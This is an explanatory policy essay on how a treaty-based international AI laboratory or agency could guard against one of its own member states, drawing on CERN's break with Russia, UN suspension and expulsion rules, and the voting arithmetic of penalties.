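# Protecting an international AI institution against one of its own member states

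## What a single government could do to a shared AI institution

An international AI institution is an organisation that several governments set up by treaty, either to build advanced artificial intelligence together or to write rules for it and check that developers obey them. Each member state gets a vote, along with chances to do harm that an outsider lacks. It can hold up the budget, take the technology, or seize a data centre on its territory. Older organisations have rules for dealing with a member that turns against them. Those rules developed around votes, dues and seats, whereas a joint AI project would own a computer file that an insider could copy.

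The proposals come in two main forms. A joint laboratory would pool its members' money, researchers and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) to build its own models. An agency would set safety standards, inspect the companies that build models, and perhaps control who may buy the most powerful chips, but it would not build models itself.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates research and development from rulemaking and enforcement in much the same way. Its precedents for a research project are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, a multinational project to develop nuclear fusion. Its precedents for a regulatory agency are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel.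 The paper also suggests that a share in jointly developed AI might persuade states to accept the rules and the monitoring.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage sketches a more ambitious laboratory, a "CERN for AI". Companies and countries would merge their work into one civilian project that would in time overtake every other developer. The partners would first build secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then push AI well beyond human ability and distribute smaller versions of it around the world. He argues that anyone who pools know-how before the chips and data centres are secure will probably have it stolen. Brundage concedes that the idea still lacks a detailed plan, and says his definition leaves open, among other things, which countries would join and how they would make decisions. Others have proposed a European AI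 laboratory, an Oxford blueprint for joint development by several countries, and an "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), named after an international satellite organisation.

### What exists in late 2026

No multinational laboratory for the most advanced AI, and no AI inspectorate, appears to exist yet. Governments have so far founded only more limited institutions. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The first signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States or any European Union member (360.ru, *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*).

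Later signatures brought the number of founding members to 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of them to approve the treaty. In November, it described the organisation as still preparing for full operation. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives the same date for the treaty's entry into force, but may have confused the two dates. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that members have already held a first summit in Beijing.

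Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that WAICO's main functions are to bring technical standards closer together, help systems work with one another and encourage open-source development. The list does not include training models or inspecting developers. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and acts as depositary (the government that keeps the treaty and receives notices from the parties), which gives it considerable influence before any vote is held. Xinhua's account of the agreement gives the organisation's seat and aims but no rule on voting, suspension or withdrawal.

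The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states adopted the terms for both in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The panel's preliminary report, the UN's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), assesses evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2023, Ho and colleagues counted work by the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union among the early international efforts to govern AI. A hostile member could spoil a report or weaken a standard in bodies like these, but it could do far more damage to a laboratory or an inspectorate.

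### Five ways to do damage

The easiest move for a single government is to veto a decision. ITER needs unanimity to adopt its budget and to elect its Director-General, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal note that warns that much of its content comes from conversations with language models. Under such a rule, one government can leave the project without money or a head for reasons unrelated to fusion. Delay would harm an AI laboratory sooner. In Brundage's scheme, the project can slow down for safety only because it is far ahead of its rivals, so a member that holds up a chip purchase for a year uses up that lead without breaking any rule. If the institution were an agency instead of a laboratory, the same government might block a finding against one of its own companies.

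A member could also pass the technology to its own armed forces or firms. For example, an engineer on loan from a defence ministry could copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and take the copy home, leaving the originals in place. Brundage also worries about training methods, because one defector could take them all to a rival project if everyone inside knew them. He would therefore experiment with dividing secrets among the staff, though he grants that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Inspectors raise a similar problem, since they learn things from auditing a company's models that foreign competitors would pay for.

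The host state, where the institution's offices, laboratories or computers are located, could send police into the data centre, cut off access from abroad and order the staff to keep working under new management. The other members would still have their votes but would no longer control the computers. Brundage allows for a project spread over several sites, which would leave the other partners with some facilities after a seizure but would also put a data centre within reach of more governments. An inspection agency has less hardware to lose, but a host could still detain its staff or take its confidential files.

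A government could also take control less visibly, by capturing the leadership. It might get a loyal official appointed as director, or put pressure on the current one, while remaining a member in good standing. If directors must be elected unanimously, it can reject every candidate but its own until the other members give in. In a laboratory, the government would mainly gain the power to change how a model behaves. Brundage wants the project to make clear who holds that power and who only has access to information. He also wants strong whistleblower channels, so that staff can expose false claims by their leaders. He warns that the outside help a project needs to be secure, such as having the US National Security Agency test its defences, could become, or look like, capture by a national security state.

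Finally, a government can leave the institution and use what it has learned there. Withdrawal usually follows a period of notice and need not involve any cheating. A member could send engineers to the laboratory for five years, give notice, call them home and start a national programme with them. The notice period may make things worse, because the state has decided to leave but still has its passwords and its seat on the council.

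Admitting only governments that the founders trust would give the institution limited protection, because the founders can learn much less about how a state will act later than about its current government. A treaty can bind a state for decades, while the government that signed it may last a few years. Voters can elect a party that campaigned against the project, or army officers can depose the cabinet that joined it. Even if the government stays in office, a stronger state may put pressure on it. Ho and colleagues mention the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to restrict sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A member that depends on a supplier state for such goods could come under pressure to vote as the supplier wishes, whether or not the supplier belongs to the institution.

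### The copy that stays behind

Members can take away a state's vote and later restore it, but they have no similar control over a model that the state has copied. Brundage calls weights "just a list of numbers", and for that reason treats keeping them secret and keeping them safe from theft as the same task. Suspending the state would not remove its copy. If the other members demanded the weights back, it could hand over one disk and keep another, and no inspector could search a whole country and prove that no further copy exists.

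Ho and colleagues name the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for an organisation that holds dangerous technology. Nuclear fuel has a known location and weight, so removing it leaves a gap in the store, and the owner could conceivably recover it. Copying a file, however, leaves the original untouched, so nothing is missing.

A state that copies a model gains a limited advantage, because it needs enough compute to run the model and the model will become outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that took $1 billion of compute to train would take about $100 million two years later, and others could reproduce it without theft. The thief's lead is therefore temporary, though a short lead may be enough if the model is sufficiently dangerous. The falling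 cost also makes it easier for a departed member to rebuild whatever it failed to copy.

The institution has to rely mainly on preventing leaks, because a penalty cannot undo one. Brundage's test for the security of a joint project is that nobody can remove model weights from its data centres without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. The prospect of a penalty may still deter a member state, and a penalty imposed after a leak can keep the offender away from the next model.

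### Penalties and the votes they need

Suspension removes some or all of a member's rights for a time, usually while its duties continue. In a mild form, the state loses only its vote and can still attend meetings and speak. Expulsion ends a state's membership against its will and does more damage to its standing. But suspension has one advantage for a laboratory with secrets to protect, because a suspended state must still do what the treaty requires of members, such as keeping secrets or giving inspectors access. An expelled state may have no such duties unless the treaty extends them beyond membership.

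Whether members impose either penalty depends on the voting rule. A simple majority of all members means more than half of the full membership. If the rule requires two-thirds of all members, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. If it requires two-thirds of those present and voting, the chair counts only votes for and against. Unanimity minus one requires every member except the accused state to agree. A veto lets a single member block the decision. In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, for instance in proportion to what they pay in.

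Forethought's note, citing the scholars Posner and Sykes, says that a higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to reach but lowers the risk that a majority exploits the states it outvotes. Governments deciding whether to join will like that protection, but it equally protects a member that has broken the rules. The note also reports a finding by Blake and Payton, from about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, that security organisations are more likely than others to use unanimity. If governments come to see advanced AI as a security matter, they may well choose unanimity too, which would make penalties hardest to impose.

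In this example, an institution has nine members, and one of them is accused of leaking model weights and votes against its own punishment. The table shows how many allies it needs among the other eight to avoid punishment.

| Rule | Votes needed for the penalty | Allies needed if they vote against | Allies needed if they only abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 5 of 9 | 4 | 4 |
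| Two-thirds of all members | 6 of 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of those present and voting | 2 for every 1 against | 3 | 7 |
| Unanimity minus one | all 8 others | 1 | 1 |
| The accused holds a veto | no number is enough | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows come from counting the states left to vote against the accused. If the accused has four allies, only four of the nine states remain, one short of a majority. If it has three allies, five remain, one short of the six needed for two-thirds. Barring the accused from the vote changes neither result, even if the rule then counts only the other eight states, because a majority of eight is still five and two-thirds of eight still rounds up to six. Under unanimity minus one, the accused has no say, but a single ally can block the decision. Two states that break the rules together can therefore protect each other by each voting against action on the other.

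Weighted votes can give a large contributor a veto. According to Forethought, the European Union has about 45% of the votes in ITER, and each other member has about 10%. If a body with those shares required two-thirds of the weighted votes to impose a penalty, the EU could block it alone, because the other members hold only 55% between them. A member with 10% would need the support of either the EU or three other members of its own size to block a penalty.

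The wording of a two-thirds rule matters most when members abstain. Many governments would rather not condemn a neighbour or trading partner, or defend a leak in public, so they abstain. If a penalty needs the votes of two-thirds of all nine members, three abstentions are enough to block it, because the accused votes against and only five votes remain. If it needs two-thirds of those present and voting, the same three abstentions leave a vote of five to one, and the penalty passes. It still passes with six abstentions, by two to one, and fails only with seven, which leave one vote on each side. Three allies could still block the penalty under this rule, but they would have to vote against it openly.

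Reluctant allies can also prevent a vote by staying away. According to a 1980 survey quoted in Forethought's note, most organisations require a majority of members to be present for a vote to count. If the accused state and four allies stay away from a meeting of nine, the remaining four cannot vote on anything.

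## CERN: its expulsion rule and the break with Russia

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires the votes of two-thirds of all members to expel one. Brundage and others want a "CERN for AI", but CERN has apparently never expelled a member. Its governing body, the Council, ended an agreement with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia had never been a member. The motion needed a two-thirds majority, and two more abstentions would have defeated it.

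### One vote each, and one way to lose it

Each member state has one vote in the Council and pays according to its national income, so a large economy pays far more than a small one for the same vote. The Council takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, but the Convention sets higher thresholds for more important matters. CERN now has 25 members, according to *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį*, a Lithuanian report published by tv3.lt in October 2026. With 25 members, the thresholds are as follows.

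| Decision | Votes needed | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member | all 25 | 1 |
| Amend the Convention | acceptance by all 25 | 1 |
| Remove a member | 17 of 25 | 9 |
| Appoint or dismiss a Director-General | 17 of 25 | 9 |
| Adopt the budget | two-thirds of those present and voting | more than a third of those voting |

A single government could deprive ITER of a budget or a director, but it cannot do this at CERN. It can still block the admission of a new member to CERN and any amendment to the CERN Convention, including one that would expose it to new penalties.

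A member loses its general right to vote only if it falls behind on its dues. Under Article V, its debt must exceed its contributions for the current year and the year before combined. Suppose a state owes 10 million Swiss francs a year and stops paying. At the end of the second year it owes 20 million, which equals the limit but does not exceed it, so it loses its vote only when the third year's contribution falls due. The Council's rules of procedure (CERN 2023) make the loss automatic, so no delegate has to vote against another member, and the state regains its vote as soon as it has paid enough. The Council can restore the vote earlier, by a two-thirds vote of all members, if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control and commits to a plan for paying the rest.

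Article XII lets a member leave without giving reasons. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a state that gave notice during 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2028, between one and two years later. It may have to stay longer if a research programme sets a minimum period of participation.

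The state keeps its vote during the notice period, and might not lose it under the arrears rule even if it stops paying. If it had no earlier debts and stopped paying in the year it gave notice, it would owe at most two years' dues when it left, which reaches but does not exceed the limit. To exclude it sooner, the other members would have to expel it.

### Removal under Article XIII

Under Article XIII, which is one sentence long, two-thirds of all member states can expel a member that fails to fulfil "its obligations under this Convention", so nine governments could block an expulsion. The article requires no warning, hearing or waiting period, and it does not distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones. An expelled state would presumably have to apply again like any newcomer, and any one member could then block its return.

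Short of expulsion, the Convention's only penalty is the loss of the vote for unpaid dues. The Council might try to impose another penalty under its general power to do what the Convention's purposes require, but the accused state could reply that the Convention guarantees its vote and lists the exceptions. Adding a suspension clause would require an amendment, and therefore the accused state's consent. The Council has gone further with associate members, a lower tier with restricted rights. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Second Session of the Council* (2025) records that the Council approved a set of possible measures against associates that fall behind on their contributions.

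The accused state can vote on its own expulsion. Under the Council's rules, every member represented at a session may vote unless it is in arrears or, for some decisions, does not take part in the research programme concerned. The accused state's delegates may also attend the closed session and read the papers. To remain a member, it needs eight of the other 24 governments to vote against expulsion, abstain or be absent.

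Article XIII covers breaches of the Convention, which places few duties on member states. They must pay their contributions, help researchers and scientific information move between countries, and respect the independence of the staff by not giving them instructions. Article II bars CERN from military work, but it does not stop a member from building weapons at home or invading a neighbour. When the Council condemned the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it appealed to CERN's values and the UN Charter. It did not have to identify a breach of the Convention, because Russia was not a member and had no obligations under it. If Russia had been a member, governments seeking to expel it would have had to connect the war to a breach of one of these duties. Members can take disputes over the Convention's meaning to the International Court of Justice.

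The Council has probably never used Article XIII, though the evidence is indirect. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that CERN had sanctioned a country only once before Russia, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution. Yugoslavia had helped found CERN but left in 1961, so that measure, too, applied to a non-member.

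### How CERN ended its work with Russia

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and had observer status. Observers may attend Council meetings and receive the papers but take no part in decisions, according to JINR's *Observer Status* (2014). The cooperation rested on a five-year agreement from 2019, which would renew for another five years unless one side gave notice at least six months beforehand.

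The Council met in extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion began. It suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes, but let existing work continue (CERN 2022). On 25 March the Council endorsed the freeze management had already imposed on exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus. It also suspended joint committees and events, and stopped admitting new researchers from institutions in the two countries.

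In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire in late 2024, but that it might decide otherwise if the situation in Ukraine changed (CERN, *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). The declaration committed the Council to very little. Scientists who already held passes could keep working until 30 November 2024, and the Council still had to vote on giving notice, so Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) overstates the change when it calls it a shift from a freeze to a complete halt.

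The Council postponed that vote in October 2023 to allow more time for the scientists' personal circumstances. On 15 December it voted to end both agreements, less than two weeks before the deadline for giving notice to Belarus, whose agreement was due to expire first. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) gives the end dates as 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. In its public statement, CERN (2023) added that Russian and Belarusian nationals could stay if they worked for an institution outside the two countries.

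CERN completed its break with Russia two years and nine months after the invasion of Ukraine. Because Russia was not a member, CERN only had to stop renewing a contract. Organisations that had Russia as a member had to act on its membership. The UN General Assembly suspended it from the Human Rights Council, and the Council of Europe expelled it.

### Seventeen votes out of twenty-three

The official record gives no count of the December vote. The Geneva Observer, relying on more than a dozen mostly anonymous sources, reports 17 votes for ending the agreements and six abstentions, by Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. The ballot was secret, so the list of abstainers is less certain than the total. Under the Council's rules, a vote of this kind is secret only if at least two members ask for it, which suggests that some governments did not want their positions known.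 Of CERN's two host states, France reportedly voted for the break and Switzerland abstained.

CERN had 23 members at the time, so a two-thirds majority of all members required 16 votes. The motion received 17. If two more members had abstained, it would have failed even though no member voted against it. If the Council had counted only votes for and against, the motion would have passed even with a dozen more abstentions.

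The renewal clause made abstaining even more powerful. The agreement would renew for another five years unless the Council acted, so eight of the 23 governments could have kept it in force by abstaining. If the agreement had instead lapsed unless two-thirds of the members voted to extend it, Russia's supporters would have needed 16 votes. On the reported figures, they had six governments at most, and some of those may have abstained only to avoid taking a position.

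If Russia had been a twenty-fourth member and everyone else had voted the same way, the 17 votes would still have met the 16 required for expulsion. But the other members might well have voted differently. Governments that expel a fellow member set a precedent that others could later use against them. They would also have had to find that Russia had breached the Convention, and Russia could have offered its vote on other Council business in exchange for support.

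### The institute at Dubna

Six months later, abstentions did save CERN's separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, founded as the Soviet answer to CERN. In March 2022 the CERN Council had suspended JINR's observer status and ruled out new joint projects with it. That June, in a companion resolution with the same title (2022), the Council promised only to review the agreement, although it acknowledged that the Russian government provided most of JINR's money.

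The Council held that review in June 2024. A motion to end the agreement fell short of a two-thirds majority, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed it. At least eight governments must have withheld their support, compared with the six reported in December, so two governments switching from yes to abstention could have changed the result. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records only that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement at its expiry on 27 January 2025.

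Borys Grynyov, the delegate from Ukraine, an associate member, had objected that Russia dominates JINR and that some of its research has military uses. Vladimir Putin had visited Dubna, where JINR is based, days before the vote. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, told Physics Today that Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. CERN's spokesperson answered that JINR is international and that relations with it are now symbolic. According to Physics Today, they are slightly more than symbolic, because existing projects continue with the scientists already involved, although the partners cannot start new ones.

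Nothing published since suggests that the Council has changed course. Under the terms of the 2022 resolution, the agreement should now run until January 2030. So CERN has cut off Russia's national institutes but kept its link with one funded mostly by Russia.

### What the break cost

In August 2023, CERN's management gave member governments a confidential fact sheet. The Geneva Observer reports that about 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists were still working with the laboratory, and that management considered 55 of them "mission critical" for running the collider. They could live in the region only while they had a contract with CERN. Management also identified about 100 cases as possible "security problems". Two sources confirmed that figure but would not explain it.

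The long notice period gave CERN time to deal with much of this. Joachim Mnich, its director for research and computing, told Physics Today that the laboratory prioritized people who could not safely return to Russia and those it needed to operate the accelerator and experiments. About 90 scientists found posts with institutions in Europe or the United States and could stay. The experiment teams also moved tasks and know-how to other institutes. Mnich thought this had worked in most cases, but said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". The following June, the director for accelerators told the Council that the machines had run with excellent availability so far that year. Both men were reporting on their own laboratory, but a serious shortage of operators would have been hard to hide.

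CERN also had to replace Russian money. Mnich put the loss at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus equipment and other contributions in kind worth 50 million francs over time. The Russian science ministry told TASS that the decision came from political pressure and would harm world science, but that Russia would not respond with similar measures.

If CERN had sent everyone home in March 2022, it might have lost the 55 specialists at once. A partner that supplies people with rare skills has leverage over the laboratory even without a vote, and the other partners can reduce that leverage only by training replacements.

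### The argument over the break

Ukrainian physicists and their allies wanted CERN to cut its ties with Russia immediately. One scientist in Kyiv argued that continuing to cooperate would legitimize the crimes of Russia's government and army. Hryn'ova argued more narrowly that Russian institutes supported the war and worked on projects with military uses. This argument fits CERN's rules better, because CERN must stay out of military research and so had a reason to examine how its partners used their skills. Several governments had already shelved scientific cooperation with Russia at home, and their delegates tended to follow government instructions.

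Many scientists disagreed. Some formed the Science4Peace Forum in spring 2022 and argued that such sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and isolated colleagues who had condemned the war at some personal risk. Others pointed out that CERN had imposed no sanctions over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan or the war in Iraq. Sasha Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY who comes from Dubna, warned that young Russians shut out of CERN might put their training to military use. The Geneva Observer's article is plainly sympathetic to this side, but it also quotes a Council member who dismissed the idea that science can stand apart from politics as "a red herring".

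Science4Peace raised a further objection in February 2024 that applies to any joint laboratory. It asked whether countries would still put large sums into a project if the other partners might one day shut them out. It said that China and countries in the Middle East, the Far East and Africa might lose trust in organisations like CERN.

So far the break with Russia has not kept other governments away from CERN. It had 23 members when it voted for the break and has 25 now. Lithuania applied for full membership in September 2026, and Chile and Ireland have signed associate membership agreements. CERN has also approved a cooperation agreement with Indonesia, and Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to expand scientists’ participation in CERN programs* reports that Kazakhstan is preparing to send more researchers.

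These cases only partly answer the objection. Lithuania and Ireland have little reason to fear being treated as Russia was, and a cooperation agreement commits Indonesia or Kazakhstan to far less than helping to build a new accelerator would. Science4Peace was worried about large investments by countries outside the Western alliance, and nobody has yet asked China or India to pay for a major part of CERN's next machine on terms that the Council could later decline to renew. An AI laboratory that hoped to bring in rival powers would face this problem from the start, because it would need their money and chips before it had anything to offer them.

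### What an AI laboratory could borrow

An AI laboratory could adopt CERN's voting rules with few changes, because they do not depend on particle physics. It is harder for one government to capture or block a director whom two-thirds of the members can appoint and dismiss than one who needs unanimous support. For expulsion, the laboratory's founders would do better to count only the votes for and against, perhaps with a minimum number in favour so that a handful of states could not expel another.

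They could also reverse CERN's renewal rule, so that access to each new model might, for example, lapse after a year unless the members voted to extend it. A state under suspicion would then lose access if the others hesitated, but an innocent state might also lose it over an unrelated quarrel. Science4Peace described this fear. A government that might end up in the minority would probably want its investment back if the others cut it off.

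The laboratory could extend the automatic penalty for unpaid dues to other breaches that outsiders can easily check. A member could lose its vote for refusing a security audit or missing a deadline for admitting inspectors. The penalty would be hard to apply to a suspected leak, because someone would have to establish that the model weights had left the laboratory and that a government was responsible, and the accused would dispute both.

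An AI institution that adopted CERN's expulsion clause would also need a treaty that imposed many more duties on its members. CERN's members do not promise to keep the laboratory's discoveries secret, and the Convention lets them withhold information from one another for reasons of national security. If the new treaty did not explicitly forbid copying an AI model, a government that copied one might argue that it had broken no obligation.

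The most useful precedent may be the freeze of March 2022, which CERN's management began before the Council endorsed it. The Convention also puts visiting researchers under the Director-General's authority. In an AI laboratory, a director with similar powers could cancel the passes and passwords of a member's staff within hours and leave the argument about votes for later. A captured director could use the same power against honest members, so the founders might make such orders expire after a few weeks unless the council confirmed them.

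CERN could safely take nearly three years to break with Russia because it had no secrets to lose. Article II obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. The Russian institutes lost jobs, data and influence over the experiments, but they can still read the papers. CERN is taking the same approach to AI. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build a model for collider physics, and CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* quotes CERN's chief information officer as saying that the work would "be shared". A member that left CERN with a copy of such a model would gain little that the others wanted to keep from it.

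A laboratory for the most powerful AI would have military value from the start, so its member states would have much stronger reasons than CERN's to hold on to their seats and to take what they could before losing them. Treating scientists and students as considerately as CERN did would be a security problem there. CERN let around 100 doctoral students who had to leave keep access to its data for a year so that they could finish their theses. It also let scientists stay if they found an employer in another country, which was enough because the main concern was institutional ties to Russia. In a secret AI project, a new employer would not protect an engineer from pressure by the government at home, where the engineer's family might still live.

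## The United Nations: a penalty the strongest members can veto

Any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a state's expulsion from the UN, whereas at CERN it takes nine of the 25 member states to block one. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 members vote, can suspend or expel a state only if the Security Council recommends it, and each permanent member can veto that recommendation. The UN has never formally expelled a member. A draft treaty from 2025 to ban superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) would give the United States and China similar power over penalties.

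### Articles 5 and 6

Article 6 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly to expel a state that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles. The Security Council must first recommend the expulsion, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. The Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority, with no veto. The International Court of Justice described this division of work in a 1962 opinion, which the United Nations cites in its survey of practice under the Charter. The Assembly makes the final decision, but it cannot vote to expel a state if a permanent member of the Council vetoes the recommendation.

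Suspension under Article 5 is harder still. The UN's Legal Counsel set out the requirements in 1970, in an opinion that the American delegate later read to the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *2281st Plenary Meeting* (1974):

1. The Security Council must have taken preventive or enforcement action against the state.
2. The Council must recommend that the Assembly suspend it.
3. The Assembly must agree by a two-thirds majority.

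A permanent member can therefore protect itself or an ally by vetoing either the enforcement action or the recommendation to suspend. Only the Council can restore a suspended state's rights, so a permanent member could also keep a state suspended even if every other member wanted it back.

The Charter obliges Security Council members to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes. This obligation does not cover decisions on membership, so it would not prevent Russia from vetoing its own expulsion, although some writers have argued that it would.

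Unpaid dues are the exception. Under Article 19, a state that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly without any recommendation from the Security Council. Venezuela had lost its vote this way by 2022.

Governments have also removed delegations without using either article. In 1971 the Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the government in Beijing, treating the matter as a question of who represented China. In 1992 it barred what was left of Yugoslavia from taking part in its work. Some states considered this a de facto expulsion, according to a later United Nations survey.

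### South Africa's empty seat

By 1974 the Assembly had been condemning apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, for more than twenty years. On 30 September it rejected the credentials of the South African delegation, the papers showing that delegates represent their government. It also asked the Security Council to review South Africa's relationship with the UN, the first such request the Council had received about a member. Kohn's *N.Z. votes on South Africa’s position in U.N* reported that the request passed by 125 votes to one, with nine abstentions.

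Kenya, Mauritania, Cameroon and Iraq proposed that the Council recommend immediate expulsion. On 30 October, ten members voted in favour, one more than the required nine, and two abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and their vetoes defeated the motion, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1974*.

None of the three defended apartheid. In the UN Security Council's *Eighteen Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1974), the French delegate argued that isolation would give a freer hand to the South Africans most opposed to change, and that one expulsion could lead to others. He doubted that expulsion would bring independence any sooner to Namibia, which South Africa occupied. The British delegate wanted to keep Article 6 for hopeless cases and hinted that Israel might be next. France and Britain had instead suggested negotiations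 through the Secretary-General, with a deadline for progress. Kenya's delegate replied that they had produced this plan only the afternoon before, and called it "a clear insult to our intelligence". He and the delegate from Cameroon accused South Africa's defenders of profiting from their ties with the country.

The British delegate also complained that other governments could support expulsion without facing its consequences because they expected a veto. If he was right, fewer than ten governments would have voted to expel South Africa had the decision been theirs. An expected veto can therefore make it hard to tell what the other members want.

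The African states then tried another approach. On 12 November, Tanzania's delegate asked the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, what the rejection of South Africa's credentials meant in practice. The Assembly had rejected them every year since 1970, but earlier presidents had treated this as a condemnation and let the delegates stay. South Africa had voted in the Assembly after the September decision. Bouteflika ruled that, after so many rejections, the Assembly must intend to keep the delegation out. He left the question of South Africa's membership to the Security Council.

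The American delegate challenged the ruling, citing the 1970 legal opinion that using credentials to exclude a member would amount to suspending it without the steps that Article 5 requires. This reading of the Charter is hard to rebut, since South Africa's papers were in order and no rival government was claiming the seat. But under the Assembly's rules the president's ruling stood unless a majority of those voting overturned it, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. The UN had 138 members at the time, so the ruling would have fallen one vote short under CERN's requirement of two-thirds of all members.

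South Africa's delegates stayed out of the Assembly until 1994, when apartheid had ended. The country remained a member throughout and still had to obey the Charter. It could return without applying again, whereas an expelled state would have needed a new recommendation from the Security Council, which a permanent member could veto. Apartheid lasted for most of those twenty years, so the exclusion did not bring quick change at home. It is difficult to say whether isolation strengthened the hardliners, as France and Britain had feared, because South Africa also faced sanctions and domestic resistance.

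The Assembly could do all this because it controlled who took part in its own meetings. An AI institution with a similar assembly might refuse to accredit a hostile state's delegates or seat them on committees, even if that state could veto its own expulsion. But the assembly would need control over something the state valued. Excluding the state's delegates from debates would do little to protect model weights if its government still had engineers in the laboratory.

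### Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council

The Assembly had a stronger legal basis for acting in April 2022. After footage emerged of civilians killed in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the United States sought to remove Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. When the Assembly voted on 7 April, 93 states were in favour, 24 were against, 58 abstained and 18 were absent.

The rule required two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions did not count. The same 93 votes would have failed if abstentions had been included in the total.

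| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 93 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of those voting for or against (117) | 78 | Passes with 15 to spare |
| Majority of all 193 members | 97 | Fails by 4 |
| Two-thirds of all 193 members | 129 | Fails by 36 |

Russia's diplomats seem to have understood how abstentions would affect the outcome. Before the vote, they sent other governments a letter asking them neither to support the motion nor to abstain, and warning that doing either would affect relations with Moscow. If 23 of the 58 abstaining states had voted no, the result would have been 93 to 47, and the motion would have fallen just short of the two-thirds it needed.

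The Assembly could act without the Security Council because it created the Human Rights Council in 2006, elects its members and can suspend one for gross and systematic violations of human rights. It had suspended one member before, Libya in 2011. But Russia's permanent seat on the Security Council comes from the Charter, which cannot be amended unless Russia ratifies the change.

The penalty was also much smaller than expulsion from the UN. Russia lost a seat it would have held only until the end of 2023, and announced on the day of the vote that it was giving the seat up. It kept its vote in the Assembly and its veto in the Security Council. The founders of an AI institution could copy this arrangement by giving control over more of what member states value, such as time on shared computers or access to new models, to committees whose members an assembly elects and can remove. But a powerful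 state would notice this and might ask for a veto there too.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which only the most powerful members would vote. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the world may need to halt progress towards superintelligence for decades because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. The treaty's institution would police AI but not build it.

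The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better chips.

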